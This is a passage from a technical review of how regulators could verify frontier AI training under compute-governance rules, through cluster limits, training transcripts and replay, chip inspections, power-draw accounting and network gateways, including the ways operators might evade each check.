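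These results are a particular problem for the fixed set, whose main barrier is a slow link. The Covenant groups synchronised every 30 steps and compressed each message about 146 times, so they exchanged over four thousand times less data than if they had sent full gradients at every step. An authority could try to slow a pod's external link by the same factor, from 25 gigabits a second to about 6 megabits. But at that speed, loading a finished 144-gigabyte model would take more than two days, and the pod would be of little use for ordinary work.

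A limit based on keys depends less on speed, because chips outside the group cannot decrypt its internal traffic. But the group still has to receive data, answer users and save finished models in a form that others can read. If training needs less communication, someone has to check this permitted traffic more closely. Interlocks would attach a log of operations by source to data, and this log faces the same difficulty with data from outside.

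### The cost of working apart

Chips that communicate little can be busy 95% of the time and still need more operations to reach the same model quality. While groups of chips work separately, their copies of the model drift apart, and averaging them gives a worse update than closely synchronised chips would produce. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) identifies this as the drawback of communicating less.

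In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), synchronising less often kept the chips busier but produced a worse model from the same amount of text. After 10 billion tokens, a DiLoCo model whose groups synchronised every 100 steps had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 18.65. Perplexity rose to 22.67 with 500 steps between exchanges and 28.17 with 1,000. Going from 100 to 500 steps also raised the share of time the chips spent computing from 36–53% to 74–85%.

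It is unclear how the penalty changes with model size. In the same experiments, extending the interval to 1,000 steps made little difference to a model with 160 million parameters but clearly harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. Douillard and colleagues report that their method instead improves relative to conventional training as models grow. Both findings could be right. Google's system synchronises each part of the model every 24 steps, and exchanges that frequent may work well for large models even if much longer intervals do not.

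No published run of this kind comes near the legal thresholds. Covenant-72B's training compute was about a twentieth of the European threshold and a two-hundredth of California's. The run was about half the size of the largest that Scher and colleagues would allow. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues thought it was unclear whether low-communication training could keep up with the frontier. They also stress that these methods change how developers can arrange their chips without reducing how much computing a model needs. Anyone who trains at the frontier this way still has to obtain a very large number of chips, so export controls and registries remain effective even if limits on cluster size weaken. However, it becomes easier to split a run among several cloud companies to stay below a reporting threshold, which is known as compute structuring.

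Memory is a further constraint. DiLoCo reduces communication between complete copies of a model, but Kryś and colleagues note that nobody has shown similar savings for tensor or pipeline parallelism, which divide a single copy among chips. Each group of chips therefore normally needs enough memory for the whole model. Conventional training uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter itself, its gradient and the running averages that guide the updates. At that rate, the 1,280 gigabytes in the draft agreement would hold a model of about 80 billion parameters. Scher and colleagues included the memory threshold specifically to hinder training spread over many small clusters.

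*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that distributed training seriously weakens rules that rely on detecting large clusters, and recommends registration thresholds for memory as well as speed. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls also consider memory bandwidth and the links inside servers. A memory threshold would also become less effective over time, because better compression of the training state would let a larger model fit in the same amount of memory.

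### Who could join separate groups

The authority that distributes keys could let a cluster grow too large by approving too many links, either by mistake or under pressure from a government. A thief with its signing key could do the same. The authority could also list a key as belonging to a genuine chip when it belongs to a device outside any enclosure. Chips would then send data to a device that is not bound by any rules, even though every chip followed its instructions correctly. For local lookup, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the devices' manufacture publish its own table of keys, so that others can compare the tables. Under central approval, rival states could program the chips to accept only certificates that both sides have signed.

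The limit also depends on every device that could pass data between groups. These include accelerators, network cards and any switches that decrypt data to perform calculations on it. Host CPUs matter too, because accelerators can exchange data through them without using the direct links. An operator would have to falsify five thousand meters to hide half the work of ten thousand metered chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that compromising a few devices that carry averaged gradients between groups could be enough to join two groups of five thousand chips. If tampering is expensive, a cluster limit is therefore much cheaper to defeat than a meter or a licence on every chip.

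If n devices could bridge two groups, and an attempt to compromise any one of them succeeds with probability q, independently of the rest, then the chance that all of them hold is

(1 − q)^n.

With a thousand such devices and a q of one in a thousand, the chance that all of them hold is only 37%. A pod with ten monitored exits and no other route out would have a 99% chance of holding, which is a reason to enclose whole racks and inspect the few points where data leave. The formula is optimistic in one respect, because devices of the same model run the same firmware and one flaw could open all of them at once.

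## Establishing which model the chips trained

A cluster limit controls which chips could have worked together, but legal duties attach to the model they produced. To apply those duties, a verifier has to link the chips' work to a particular file of weights, which no single chip holds in full during a large run.

### Pieces, steps and descendants

The earlier example model of 500 billion parameters has about a terabyte of weights. If ten thousand chips hold 125 copies, 80 chips share each copy and each chip holds a 12.5-gigabyte piece. A hash can identify that piece. The chip in the same position in another copy holds an identical piece, which has the same hash. But the other 79 chips in the first copy hold pieces with unrelated hashes, and nothing in the hashes shows that the pieces belong to the same model.

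The weights also change at every training step, and a piece's hash after a step is unrelated to its hash before. If the model trains on 20 trillion tokens and each step processes 16 million, the run takes 1.25 million steps over about ten weeks. The cluster therefore produces 100 million different pieces, and only the last 80 match the finished model.

A developer can also derive one model from another by fine-tuning or distillation. In distillation, the developer trains a new model on an older model's outputs, so the two may behave alike without sharing any weights. A hash of the finished file doesn't show whether a model was derived in either way. Yet European law can count the compute another company used to train the original weights towards the new model's total.

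### Snapshots and transcripts

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to link chips to models in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model from DeepMind. The scheme has five steps:

1. At random times, firmware on each chip hashes the piece of weights in the chip's memory and stores the hash in a protected log.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript of each run, with the data and their order, the code and settings, and saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints.
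3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their logs.
4. For each hash, the developer presents a transcript of a run in which that piece of weights occurred.
5. The verifier replays parts of the transcript on a trusted cluster to check that the stated data and code lead from one checkpoint to the next.

Shavit would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could quietly assemble a large cluster out of inspectors' reach.

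On its own, the hash of one piece of the weights is useless to a verifier. It becomes evidence when the developer has to explain it, because nobody can feasibly construct other weights with the same hash. A valid transcript identifies which operations belonged to the run, information that meters lack, so a regulator could work out the model's legal total.

The match has to be exact, which makes storage a problem. Keeping all 1.25 million versions of the example model would take more than an exabyte (a million terabytes). Saving one checkpoint every thousand steps would take only 1.25 petabytes. But to match a hash recorded between two checkpoints, the developer would have to recompute the weights bit for bit, or have saved the hashed piece of the weights when the chip recorded the hash.

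### How many chips to inspect

The sampling formula for checking outside data also works for chips. If a run used a share f of all the chips on the inspectors' list, inspecting n chips at random finds at least one from the run with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a training run used 1% of the chips on the list, inspecting 299 chips at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that it used. The number of inspections needed depends on that share and hardly at all on the size of the list, so 299 are enough whether the run used a hundred chips out of ten thousand or ten thousand out of a million.

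The formula assumes that every chip in the run has at least one hash from that run in its log. If only a share s of them do, f × s replaces f. Suppose each chip records a hash once a week on average, at random times. The probability that a chip records at least one hash while working on a run for t weeks is then 1 − e^(−t). This is nearly 1 for a ten-week run, but only 35% for a three-day run.

| Share of chips used in the run | Inspections for a 95% chance, if every log has a hash from the run | If half the logs have one |
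|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Finding a chip is not enough to reconstruct the run. The log of one chip from the example would contain about ten hashes, each of an eightieth of the model at one moment. The same log could come from a run on 80 chips or on 80,000. The inspectors also could not estimate the run's size by counting its chips in their sample, because chips that held different pieces of the model, or recorded their hashes at different steps, have no hashes in common. Only the transcript shows that those chips belong to the same run. If the developer provides no transcript, the inspectors know that some training is unexplained, but not how much.

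### Telling training from use

Many of the hashes in the logs would come from chips answering users' questions. A 2026 proposal would separate these from training by counting the distinct hashes from each chip. A small controller on the circuit board would hash the weights sent to the chip and keep a list of the results. A chip that serves a finished model loads the same weights repeatedly, so a few thousand distinct hashes would suggest that nobody was updating them. A chip in the example training run would produce 1.25 million in ten weeks.

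By the proposal's estimate, adding such a controller could take a few months, whereas changing the chip itself would take more than two years. The count would not identify the model or the other chips in the run. It would also work only if the controller can recognise weights among the other data and training gives every chip new weights very often. The second condition can fail in reinforcement learning, because some chips only generate answers for the model to learn from and may receive new weights much less often.

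### Replaying part of a run

The method for checking a transcript predates Shavit's scheme. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed it for settling disputes over who owns a model and for checking training that a company had outsourced. The developer saves the weights every k steps and records which examples each step used, their hashes, and settings such as the size of the updates. The developer then encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and can publish a timestamp.

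To check a segment, the verifier loads the saved weights W_t, repeats the next k steps with the recorded data and obtains W′_(t+k). The segment passes if

d(W′_(t+k), W_(t+k)) ≤ δ,

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance for small numerical differences. To save computing, Jia and colleagues replay only the largest updates in each pass through the data, where they expect a forger's errors to be easiest to detect.

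A successful replay shows that the recorded data and code lead from one checkpoint approximately to the next. It doesn't prove that the developer's chips did that computation, or that the segments nobody replayed are genuine. To support those claims, Jia and colleagues rely on how much computing a forgery would need. Gradient descent is hard to run backwards, and by their analysis, working out a false history that way from finished weights takes at least as much computing as training did.

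The method can also trace fine-tuning. If a run starts from random weights, a statistical test checks that they fit the claimed distribution. If it starts from another model, the developer must supply that model's proof too, and so on back to a random start. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust. The chance that a genuine chain passes is the product of the chances for each link, so a chain of three links that each pass 99% of the time passes about 97% of the time. A distilled model starts from random weights, so its chain ends there. Its only connection to the older model is through the training data, so the verifier would have to find out where that data came from.

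### How reliable replay is

In 2023 Shavit still considered the existing versions of proof-of-learning heuristic, because they resisted the forgeries researchers had thought of but had not been proven to resist others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains the gap with two requirements. A transcript is faithful if running it gives the claimed results, and unique if nobody could in practice have produced it without doing the declared work. Replaying a transcript tests only whether it is faithful.

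*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added tests for the second. The developer commits in advance to a random training seed, which makes it harder to choose starting weights or a data order that suits a false history. The verifier also checks whether each checkpoint fits its most recent data unusually well, because models briefly memorise the data they have just trained on. These tests caught all the attacks then known from proof-of-learning research.

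*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that the memorisation test cannot reliably detect extra, undeclared data. Baker and colleagues point out that a random data order is incompatible with training in which the model generates its own data as it learns.

Random replay is likely to miss false segments when there are only a few. If one of a run's 1,250 segments is false and the verifier replays 50, it has a 4% chance of selecting the false one. A transcript that joins two separate runs might contain just one false segment, at the join. Baker and colleagues therefore favour running low-compute tests on every segment, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the weights. The timing of the selection also matters. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer first publishes a combined hash of its checkpoints. A random number that did not exist before then, such as the hash of the next block in a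 blockchain, determines which segments the verifier replays.

Replaying training rarely gives exactly the same result, even when the developer is honest. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and chips do not always add in the same order. *Hawkeye* (2026) reports that results can differ between two kinds of chip, or on one chip with a different schedule. A verifier can accept small differences, as Jia and colleagues do, but a recomputed piece that differs in even one bit will not match a hash from a chip's log.

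Engineers can force a fixed order of operations, but this slows computation. *Verde* (2025) reports an overhead of about 60% for a Llama model with a billion parameters when the order is the same on different kinds of hardware. The overhead is smaller when the order is fixed on only one kind of chip. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. For tensor parallelism, however, where chips share each matrix, it reports that the existing deterministic settings reduce communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%. *OVIG* (2026) concludes that exact replay is difficult to deploy in optimised training and uses a measured tolerance instead.

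Liu and Sharma built the most complete working system so far. At every update, their software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much smaller matrix and hashes the result to make a fingerprint, which is faster than copying out all the weights. The verifier also replays a small share of the updates. A false update that leaves the fingerprint unchanged has to alter many weights at once, which makes it easier to detect in a replay. With 1% of updates replayed, the system detected nearly all substitutions of training data large enough to affect the model's behaviour. At that rate, by the same arithmetic as for chips, the verifier would have a 95% chance of replaying at least one of 299 false updates.

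The overhead was at most 19% in time and 11% in memory for a model with 2 billion parameters on two GPUs. The model in the example is 250 times larger. The faster version also assumes that the developer cannot forge or alter the program that signs the records, although this program runs on the developer's machines and relies on disguised code for protection.

### Certificates for a whole workload

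Baker and colleagues describe a method for recording a model's history while the chips are working. System software protected by secure boot would sign a workload certificate, which could identify the code and data that produced a particular model. A limited version already exists as open-source software.

When loading a job, the developer declares whether it is training or inference and which memory locations or data packets hold the weights and the data. The system software then checks this declaration, or signs a log for the verifier to check later. The host CPU can also list the chips' identities in the workload certificate, so that the certificate covers a known group of chips.

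The software has to examine activity inside the cluster. Baker and colleagues warn against simply hashing everything that enters the cluster as the training data and everything that leaves it as the weights, because an output that looks harmless could contain encoded weights, and the cluster could generate synthetic training data that never crosses its boundary. In data-parallel training, for example, the software could look for the weights in the regular exchanges that keep the copies of the model identical. Baker and colleagues list the reliable identification of code, weights and data, even when the operator disguises them, as an unsolved problem.

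Valid certificates are also of little use if the operator can delete others. One remedy is for each chip to keep a permanent count of the certificates it has issued, which the verifier compares with the number it has received. Both the certificates and the count depend on the chip's security, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips are robust enough. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and secure start-up.

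### Zero-knowledge proofs

Transcripts and certificates both require a trusted machine to process the developer's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it uses cryptography to convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The statement could be that a certain procedure, applied to data with one hash, produced weights with another hash.

Training is much harder to prove than inference because it is long, often involves randomness and builds each step on the last, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 1.25 million steps would take about 36 years, and each step of the example model involves far more computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and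 colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that such proofs would add about 500,000 times the computation of training itself.

Liang and colleagues simplify the task by proving only how a finished model scores on test texts. The developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor then chooses the texts, and the developer proves the score. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds and checking the proof took less than half a second. The proof ties the score to a particular model without revealing its weights. But it would look the same whether training had taken 10^24 operations or 10^26, so it cannot support a compute threshold.

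Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that proofs about the training itself could become practical. In their design, the developer publishes hashes of the dataset, architecture and starting weights. During the run, chips hash selected intermediate results at every step, while devices installed by the auditor hash the traffic between servers. If the auditor challenges a step, the developer repeats it on its own chips and proves that a random sample of the values matches both sets of hashes. The developer could also use the system during the run to prove that the compute used so far was below a threshold.

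They estimate that this would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training, and that a proof of concept would take about three years, until mid-2029. Nobody has built the system yet, and thirteen research and engineering problems remain open. The design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It excludes models such as DeepSeek-V3, as well as reinforcement learning, training across several data centres and traffic between chips in one server.

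### The firmware, the draw and the replay

Until such proofs are practical, a verifier has to rely on snapshots, inspections and replays. The snapshot firmware must find the weights in the chip's memory, because a correctly signed hash of other data proves nothing about the model. Anyone who can sign firmware updates could change what every chip records. An operator who tampers with chips one at a time gains much less. Falsifying the logs of half the chips in a run only doubles the number of inspections needed, from 299 to 598 for a run that used 1% of the chips.

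The inspectors need a complete list of chips and a way to choose among them that the operator can't predict or influence. They also need a rule for selected chips that are missing or broken. If the operator could offer substitutes, the sample would no longer be random and the formula would not apply. An inspector working with the operator could have the same effect by choosing which chips to visit.

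The replay needs a large cluster. Training the example model takes about 8 terabytes of memory, so replaying even one segment would normally require around a hundred H100s. Replaying 1% of the run would take a thousand chips a week, with each chip performing 10^15 operations a second. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control of this cluster. The verifier would supply, secure and operate the chips, while the developer would supervise their use and control what information leaves the building, perhaps only a pass or a fail. If someone compromised the verifier's chips or software, a false transcript could pass even if every log and inspection was sound.

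## Accounting for all the computing done in a data centre

A successful replay shows that the declared data and code lead to the declared model, but the chips may have done other work. In compute accounting, the verifier checks for that work by estimating all the computing a data centre did or could have done, subtracting the declared work that passed its checks, and asking whether enough remains for a prohibited training run. According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), the operator has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain to carry out a violation.

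To measure a single training run, a verifier has to know which operations on every chip belonged to it at every moment. Accounting for all the computing in a data centre requires that knowledge only for declared work, for which the operator has to supply the evidence. The verifier treats everything else as possible training, so operators also have to explain ordinary activities such as answering customers' questions and running experiments.

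### Three ways to balance the account

Baker and colleagues describe three options, all of which use sensors outside the chips and so could work with existing hardware. A chip-hour is one chip active for one hour.

| Option | How the verifier finds the total | What a declared workload explains |
|---|---|---|
| A: assume efficient use | Counts active chip-hours | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation) |
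| B: estimate operations | Infers operations from power draw and other measurements | Declared operations × hardware operations per declared operation |
| C: compare signatures | Counts active chip-hours | Hours in which the measurements match a checked workload |

Take option A and a data centre with 10,000 chips. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, close to the H100's, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. In 30 days the chips supply 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator declares a training run of 5 × 10^24 operations, and a replay supports the claim. At 50% utilisation the run explains

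5 × 10^24 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.5) ≈ 2.8 million chip-hours,

which leaves 4.4 million unexplained. At 40% utilisation it would explain 3.5 million and leave 3.7 million.

A hidden run of 10^25 operations would need 5.6 million chip-hours at 50% utilisation, which is more than the 4.4 million unexplained, but only 4.3 million at 65%. A second month with as many unexplained chip-hours would leave room for the run at either rate. The operator could also have used the unexplained hours to train the declared model further, which at 50% utilisation would bring that model's total to 1.3 × 10^25 operations. To rule out both possibilities, the operator has to explain most of the remaining hours or show that the chips were off.

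Some chip-hours need no detailed explanation. Scher and Thiergart distinguish affirmative claims, that chips did a particular job, from negative claims, that they could not have contributed to a prohibited one. If a small pod's link to other chips is too slow for ordinary distributed training, the verifier can set the pod's hours aside, whatever its chips were computing and however heavily they were used. This works less well as developers learn to train with little communication between pods.

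Counting chip-hours is fairly easy. Cloud companies already bill by them, and Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the unit that supplies each server, with tamper-evident packaging and cameras. The verifier also has to check the chips' peak speed, because a manufacturer in the operator's country might understate it. If the true peak were twice the stated one, the formula would give twice as many chip-hours as the work needed at the assumed utilisation. Comparing the chips with known models would provide a rough check, and taking some apart to scan their circuits would provide a better one.

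### How utilisation errors grow

Utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the quality of the software. Suppose the verifier assumes 40% in the example, but the operator's engineers achieve 50%. The run takes 2.8 million chip-hours, but the verifier allows 3.5 million for it, leaving 0.7 million in which the operator could hide 1.25 × 10^24 operations. If the verifier instead assumes 50% and an honest operator achieves only 40%, 0.7 million chip-hours of honest work look suspicious.

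Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high utilisation because this makes it harder to hide work, but it also causes more false alarms. DeepSeek-V3's main run used 2.66 million chip-hours for 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At 50% of the chips' 16-bit peak, the formula accounts for only 1.85 million of those hours. DeepSeek would have had to explain the other 0.8 million, even though it had used them all on the declared run.

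The same percentage error leaves more computing unaccounted for in a larger data centre. The table's figures are based on the assumption that each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations a second and runs at 50% utilisation all year.

| Chips | Operations in a year | 1% of them | Share equal to 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 6.3% |
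| 100,000 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 0.63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 0.063% |

In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 1% error in accounting for a year's computing is enough to hide a training run above the European threshold. To rule out such a run, a verifier would have to account for more than 99.3% of the year's computing. To rule out a run above the Californian threshold of 10^26 operations, the verifier would have to account for about 94%.

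Verifiers could narrow the error with better estimates of the best achievable utilisation, based on records of similar workloads or a theoretical model of the computation. Baker and colleagues also suggest helping an inefficient operator reach the assumed rate. This would transfer some technology between rivals, but only a limited amount, since training commonly reaches around 50% utilisation already.

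An operator could also overstate the number of operations it performed. It could declare the same job twice with small changes, or submit code containing calculations that the chips never performed. It could also declare that a large model had answered a set of questions when a cheaper method had predicted the answers. Verifiers could search for near-duplicates, examine the code, and require the operator to reproduce intermediate results as well as final answers. Baker and colleagues consider calculations that were never performed the hardest of these false declarations to detect.

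### Estimating operations from power

Option B tries to avoid assumptions about utilisation by measuring how much the chips computed. Every operation uses energy, so the number of operations over a period is

N = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt,

where P is the power draw and e the number of operations the chip performs per joule. A meter on the supply cable measures P, and the verifier has to estimate e.

The result counts all hardware operations, including those a chip repeats to save memory, so there can be eight operations for every six declared. A verifier who makes no allowance for repetition could then account for only three-quarters of an honest developer's work. But a verifier who always allows eight operations for every six declared would let a developer who repeats nothing hide extra work equal to a third of the declared total. An agreement could forbid repetition, but that would make training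 considerably less efficient. Inference involves no such repetition by default, so option B suits it better.

Estimating e is harder still. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the energy per operation on Nvidia's A100. It ranged from 0.79 picojoules for 8-bit multiplications of zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit multiplications of numbers chosen to use a lot of energy, a factor of 25. The number format had the largest effect, changing the energy by a factor of 13.5. The values being multiplied changed it by a factor of almost two. Voltage also affects the energy per operation, but the researchers could not control it on the computers they used.

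The operator can exploit this range by doing the declared work cheaply and spending the saved energy on something else. Let C_d be the declared operations, and let their cost lie anywhere between r_min and r_max. Let ΔE be the uncertainty in the energy the chip uses for everything except computing, and r_h the lowest cost of a hidden operation. The energy reading then allows at most

C_h = [(r_max − r_min) × C_d + ΔE] / r_h

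hidden operations, which must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Even if the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation could have used anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, while a hidden 8-bit operation can use as little as 0.51. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, and the verifier cannot use the power reading to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's full capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This is an upper bound, and real schedules may never reach it. But Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs with matching energy use, and in one pair the dishonest job hid work equal to 41% of capacity.

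Further checks would reduce the bound:

| Added condition | Hidden work not excluded, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Meter and known number format only | 116% |
| Verifier repeats the declared work under known clock and memory conditions | 34% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the tested language-model calculations | 7.1% |
| Chip stays warm and loaded throughout | 5.9% |

Nobody yet has a deployable way to observe the chip's clock from outside, and without one, repeating the declared work leaves the bound near 100%. All the measurements come from A100s and their built-in energy sensors, and Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the bound to a whole facility. If the 5.9% bound applied to 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, it would come to 1.9 × 10^26 operations a year, almost twice the Californian threshold. At that scale, a power meter could help account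 for the computing, but on its own it would leave too much unaccounted for.

Even an accurate meter may leave the number of operations uncertain, because the same reading can fit different numbers for different workloads. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers. The first server's reading fits either 100 operations of workload A or 200 of B, and the second's fits either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could claim to have run 100 of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, when it actually ran 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. The verifier can counter this by accepting only efficient combinations, since nobody with these two servers would sensibly run A on the first and B on the second.

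### Recognising workloads by their power draw

Option C uses the pattern of power draw instead of total energy. If an hour's readings look like those of a workload the verifier has checked, that hour counts as explained.

Training has a recognisable electrical pattern, at least on one chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current of an Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. Their program distinguished training from inference and from work unrelated to AI with 97% accuracy, on models that had not been used to develop it. They then disguised training in four ways and tested the program on each disguise after preparing it with the other three. For three of the four disguises, it detected training at least 99% of the time.

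A verifier can record only permitted work and flag whatever differs from it, so it doesn't have to anticipate disguises. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 with a small, 168-million-parameter model. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

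These results depend on the reference recordings. If the operator forgets to declare a kind of work, the detector raises constant alarms, which reveal the mistake. But an operator who trains a model while the verifier is making the recordings can hide later training from the detector without setting off an alarm. In Kimpson's experiment, 18 samples of training (90 seconds) among 340 samples of declared work were enough to hide one of the disguised runs completely. Baker and colleagues point out that an operator might also find a way to do a declared job in fewer chip-hours while keeping its usual power pattern. The spare hours would then appear to have gone to the declared job.

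A meter for a whole building is cheaper than a probe on every chip, but it mixes many signals. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips compute at the same time and then exchange gradients, so their combined power rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of runs whose operators did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most successful disguise, which widely varied the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but the program still detected at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small experiments, training this way took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

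Such a disguise would make a hidden run much more expensive, and the extra operations would also have to fit into the account. However, the evidence comes from a simulated data centre, and other machines with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms. The program detects only that training took place, so the verifier would still need the accounts or a transcript to determine the run's size.

### Recording what crosses the boundary

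A data centre's network traffic provides evidence that doesn't depend on energy or utilisation. The boundary design by Cankaya and colleagues, mentioned earlier as a possible record of outside data, puts a gateway on each link to the outside world. It works as follows:

1. Equipment at the edge of the data centre removes the encryption from incoming traffic and passes it to the gateway. Outgoing traffic takes the same route in reverse.
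2. The gateway overwrites parts of the message headers that could carry hidden information, and releases messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries little.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator stores the contents.
4. Later, the verifier selects some of the hashes, and the operator must submit the matching contents to a secure facility.
5. The facility runs the declared model on the stored questions and checks that this reproduces the recorded answers and their hash.

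A hash can cover part of an answer or more than one answer. Suppose each hash covers 150 network messages, each containing one token, and the model gives two answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash then covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The operator has to keep an index of which answers each hash covers, so that it can submit both questions if the verifier selects that hash.

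The optical splitters that replace a jointly trusted processor divide the light in a fibre, so they need no software and cannot alter the signal. One splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else has left the building. The operator also controls when the hashes go out, because otherwise the verifier's device could encode secrets in their timing. A second splitter lets the verifier's device confirm that the operator has not changed the hashes.

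Some header fields have to contain unpredictable numbers, since an attacker who could guess them might take over a connection. If one side chose these numbers alone, it could hide messages in them, so each side commits to a number before it learns the other's. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them bitwise. The result is random as long as at least one side chose at random, and both sides can check through their splitters that the gateway used the result.

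Storage appears affordable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that for 100,000 chips generating 200 million tokens a second, storing a year of outgoing traffic would take 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. This is less than 1% of the cost of the data centre, even though the estimate assumes very wasteful storage. A verifier could breach privacy by hashing every possible short text in advance and looking up the matches. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues suggest grouping at least ten tokens in each message.

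The main purpose is to catch results that leave the site. If an operator tried to send the weights of an undeclared model off-site, about a terabyte for the earlier example, the traffic would not match any declared workload. If it instead used the undeclared model to answer customers, replaying the declared model would usually give different answers.

A patient operator could still leak data through the model's answers. Because replay is inexact, the verifier has to tolerate some variation, and the operator can use that variation to encode about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, or a terabyte in less than three days. Exactly repeatable inference would close most of this channel. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek has already released software for it, supposedly with little loss of speed. The operator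 could also leak data by faking hardware failures, but far less of it, around a thousand bits a day.

The gateway does not detect work that stays inside the data centre, and a cluster can train for ten weeks without sending anything out. The outcome of a secret experiment might also fit into a few bits, which no gateway could reliably stop. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want separate checks on how busy the chips were. The two kinds of evidence complement each other, because answers that pass a replay also account for chip-hours. If the chips were active all month but the record contains only half the answers they could have produced, the operator has to explain the rest of the time.

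### Taps between chips

An account can balance even though the operator has broken a rule. Agreements might restrict a model's training data, design or use, and two workloads with the same number of operations can differ in all three. A total of operations, or of hours spent on training and inference, is too coarse to check such rules, so a verifier would need evidence about individual workloads. Scher and Thiergart likewise think that high-level measurements such as power draw are unlikely to help verify a model's data or architecture.

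Taps on the network between servers could copy some of the data that chips exchange while they work, such as gradients and layer outputs. A verifier could then compare these samples with a replay of the declared job. Unlike a boundary gateway, the taps could detect a hidden run before its results leave the building.

Traffic inside a data centre is difficult to record because there is so much of it. The network between DeepSeek's servers can carry 50 gigabytes a second per chip, and at that capacity 100,000 chips could exchange up to 5 petabytes a second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that only about 40 gigabytes a second would cross the data centre's boundary. Their paper, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, concludes that taps inside the data centre would probably have to record random samples of the traffic, and that operators would have to introduce them in stages.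 These internal taps would add roughly 0.2% to 1.5% to the upfront cost of the data centre, compared with less than 0.01% for taps at the boundary.

As with inspecting chips, a few hundred random samples would probably reveal a large run that communicates constantly, but low-communication training would produce less traffic between groups of chips. Taps between servers also don't capture data that travel over NVLink, so they could miss much of the training done by a group that fits into one rack. According to Baker and colleagues, nobody yet has a reliable method to confirm from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared workload.

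### The site, the sensors and the analysis facility

All these methods require physical control of the site. A hidden power cable or an unmetered generator could power chips whose hours are never counted, although inspectors could check the meter readings against the cooling equipment and the heat the building gives off. A secret network link would bypass the gateway. The operator could also try to send data by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya and colleagues compare this to an insider threat, because the operator is trying to communicate with its own equipment. The account also omits chips in undeclared data centres.

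The sensors have to report correctly, and whoever installs them has the best opportunity to falsify their readings. A meter that reads 1% low on 100,000 chips could miss more computing in a year than the European threshold, so even small calibration errors matter. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the devices on site while the operator watches, and that the operator be allowed to take apart a random sample of them to look for unauthorised functions. At the boundary gateway, splitters remove the need for a shared processor, but each side still has to trust its own processor. If the operator secretly gained control of the verifier's hashing device, the operator could leave traffic out of the record.

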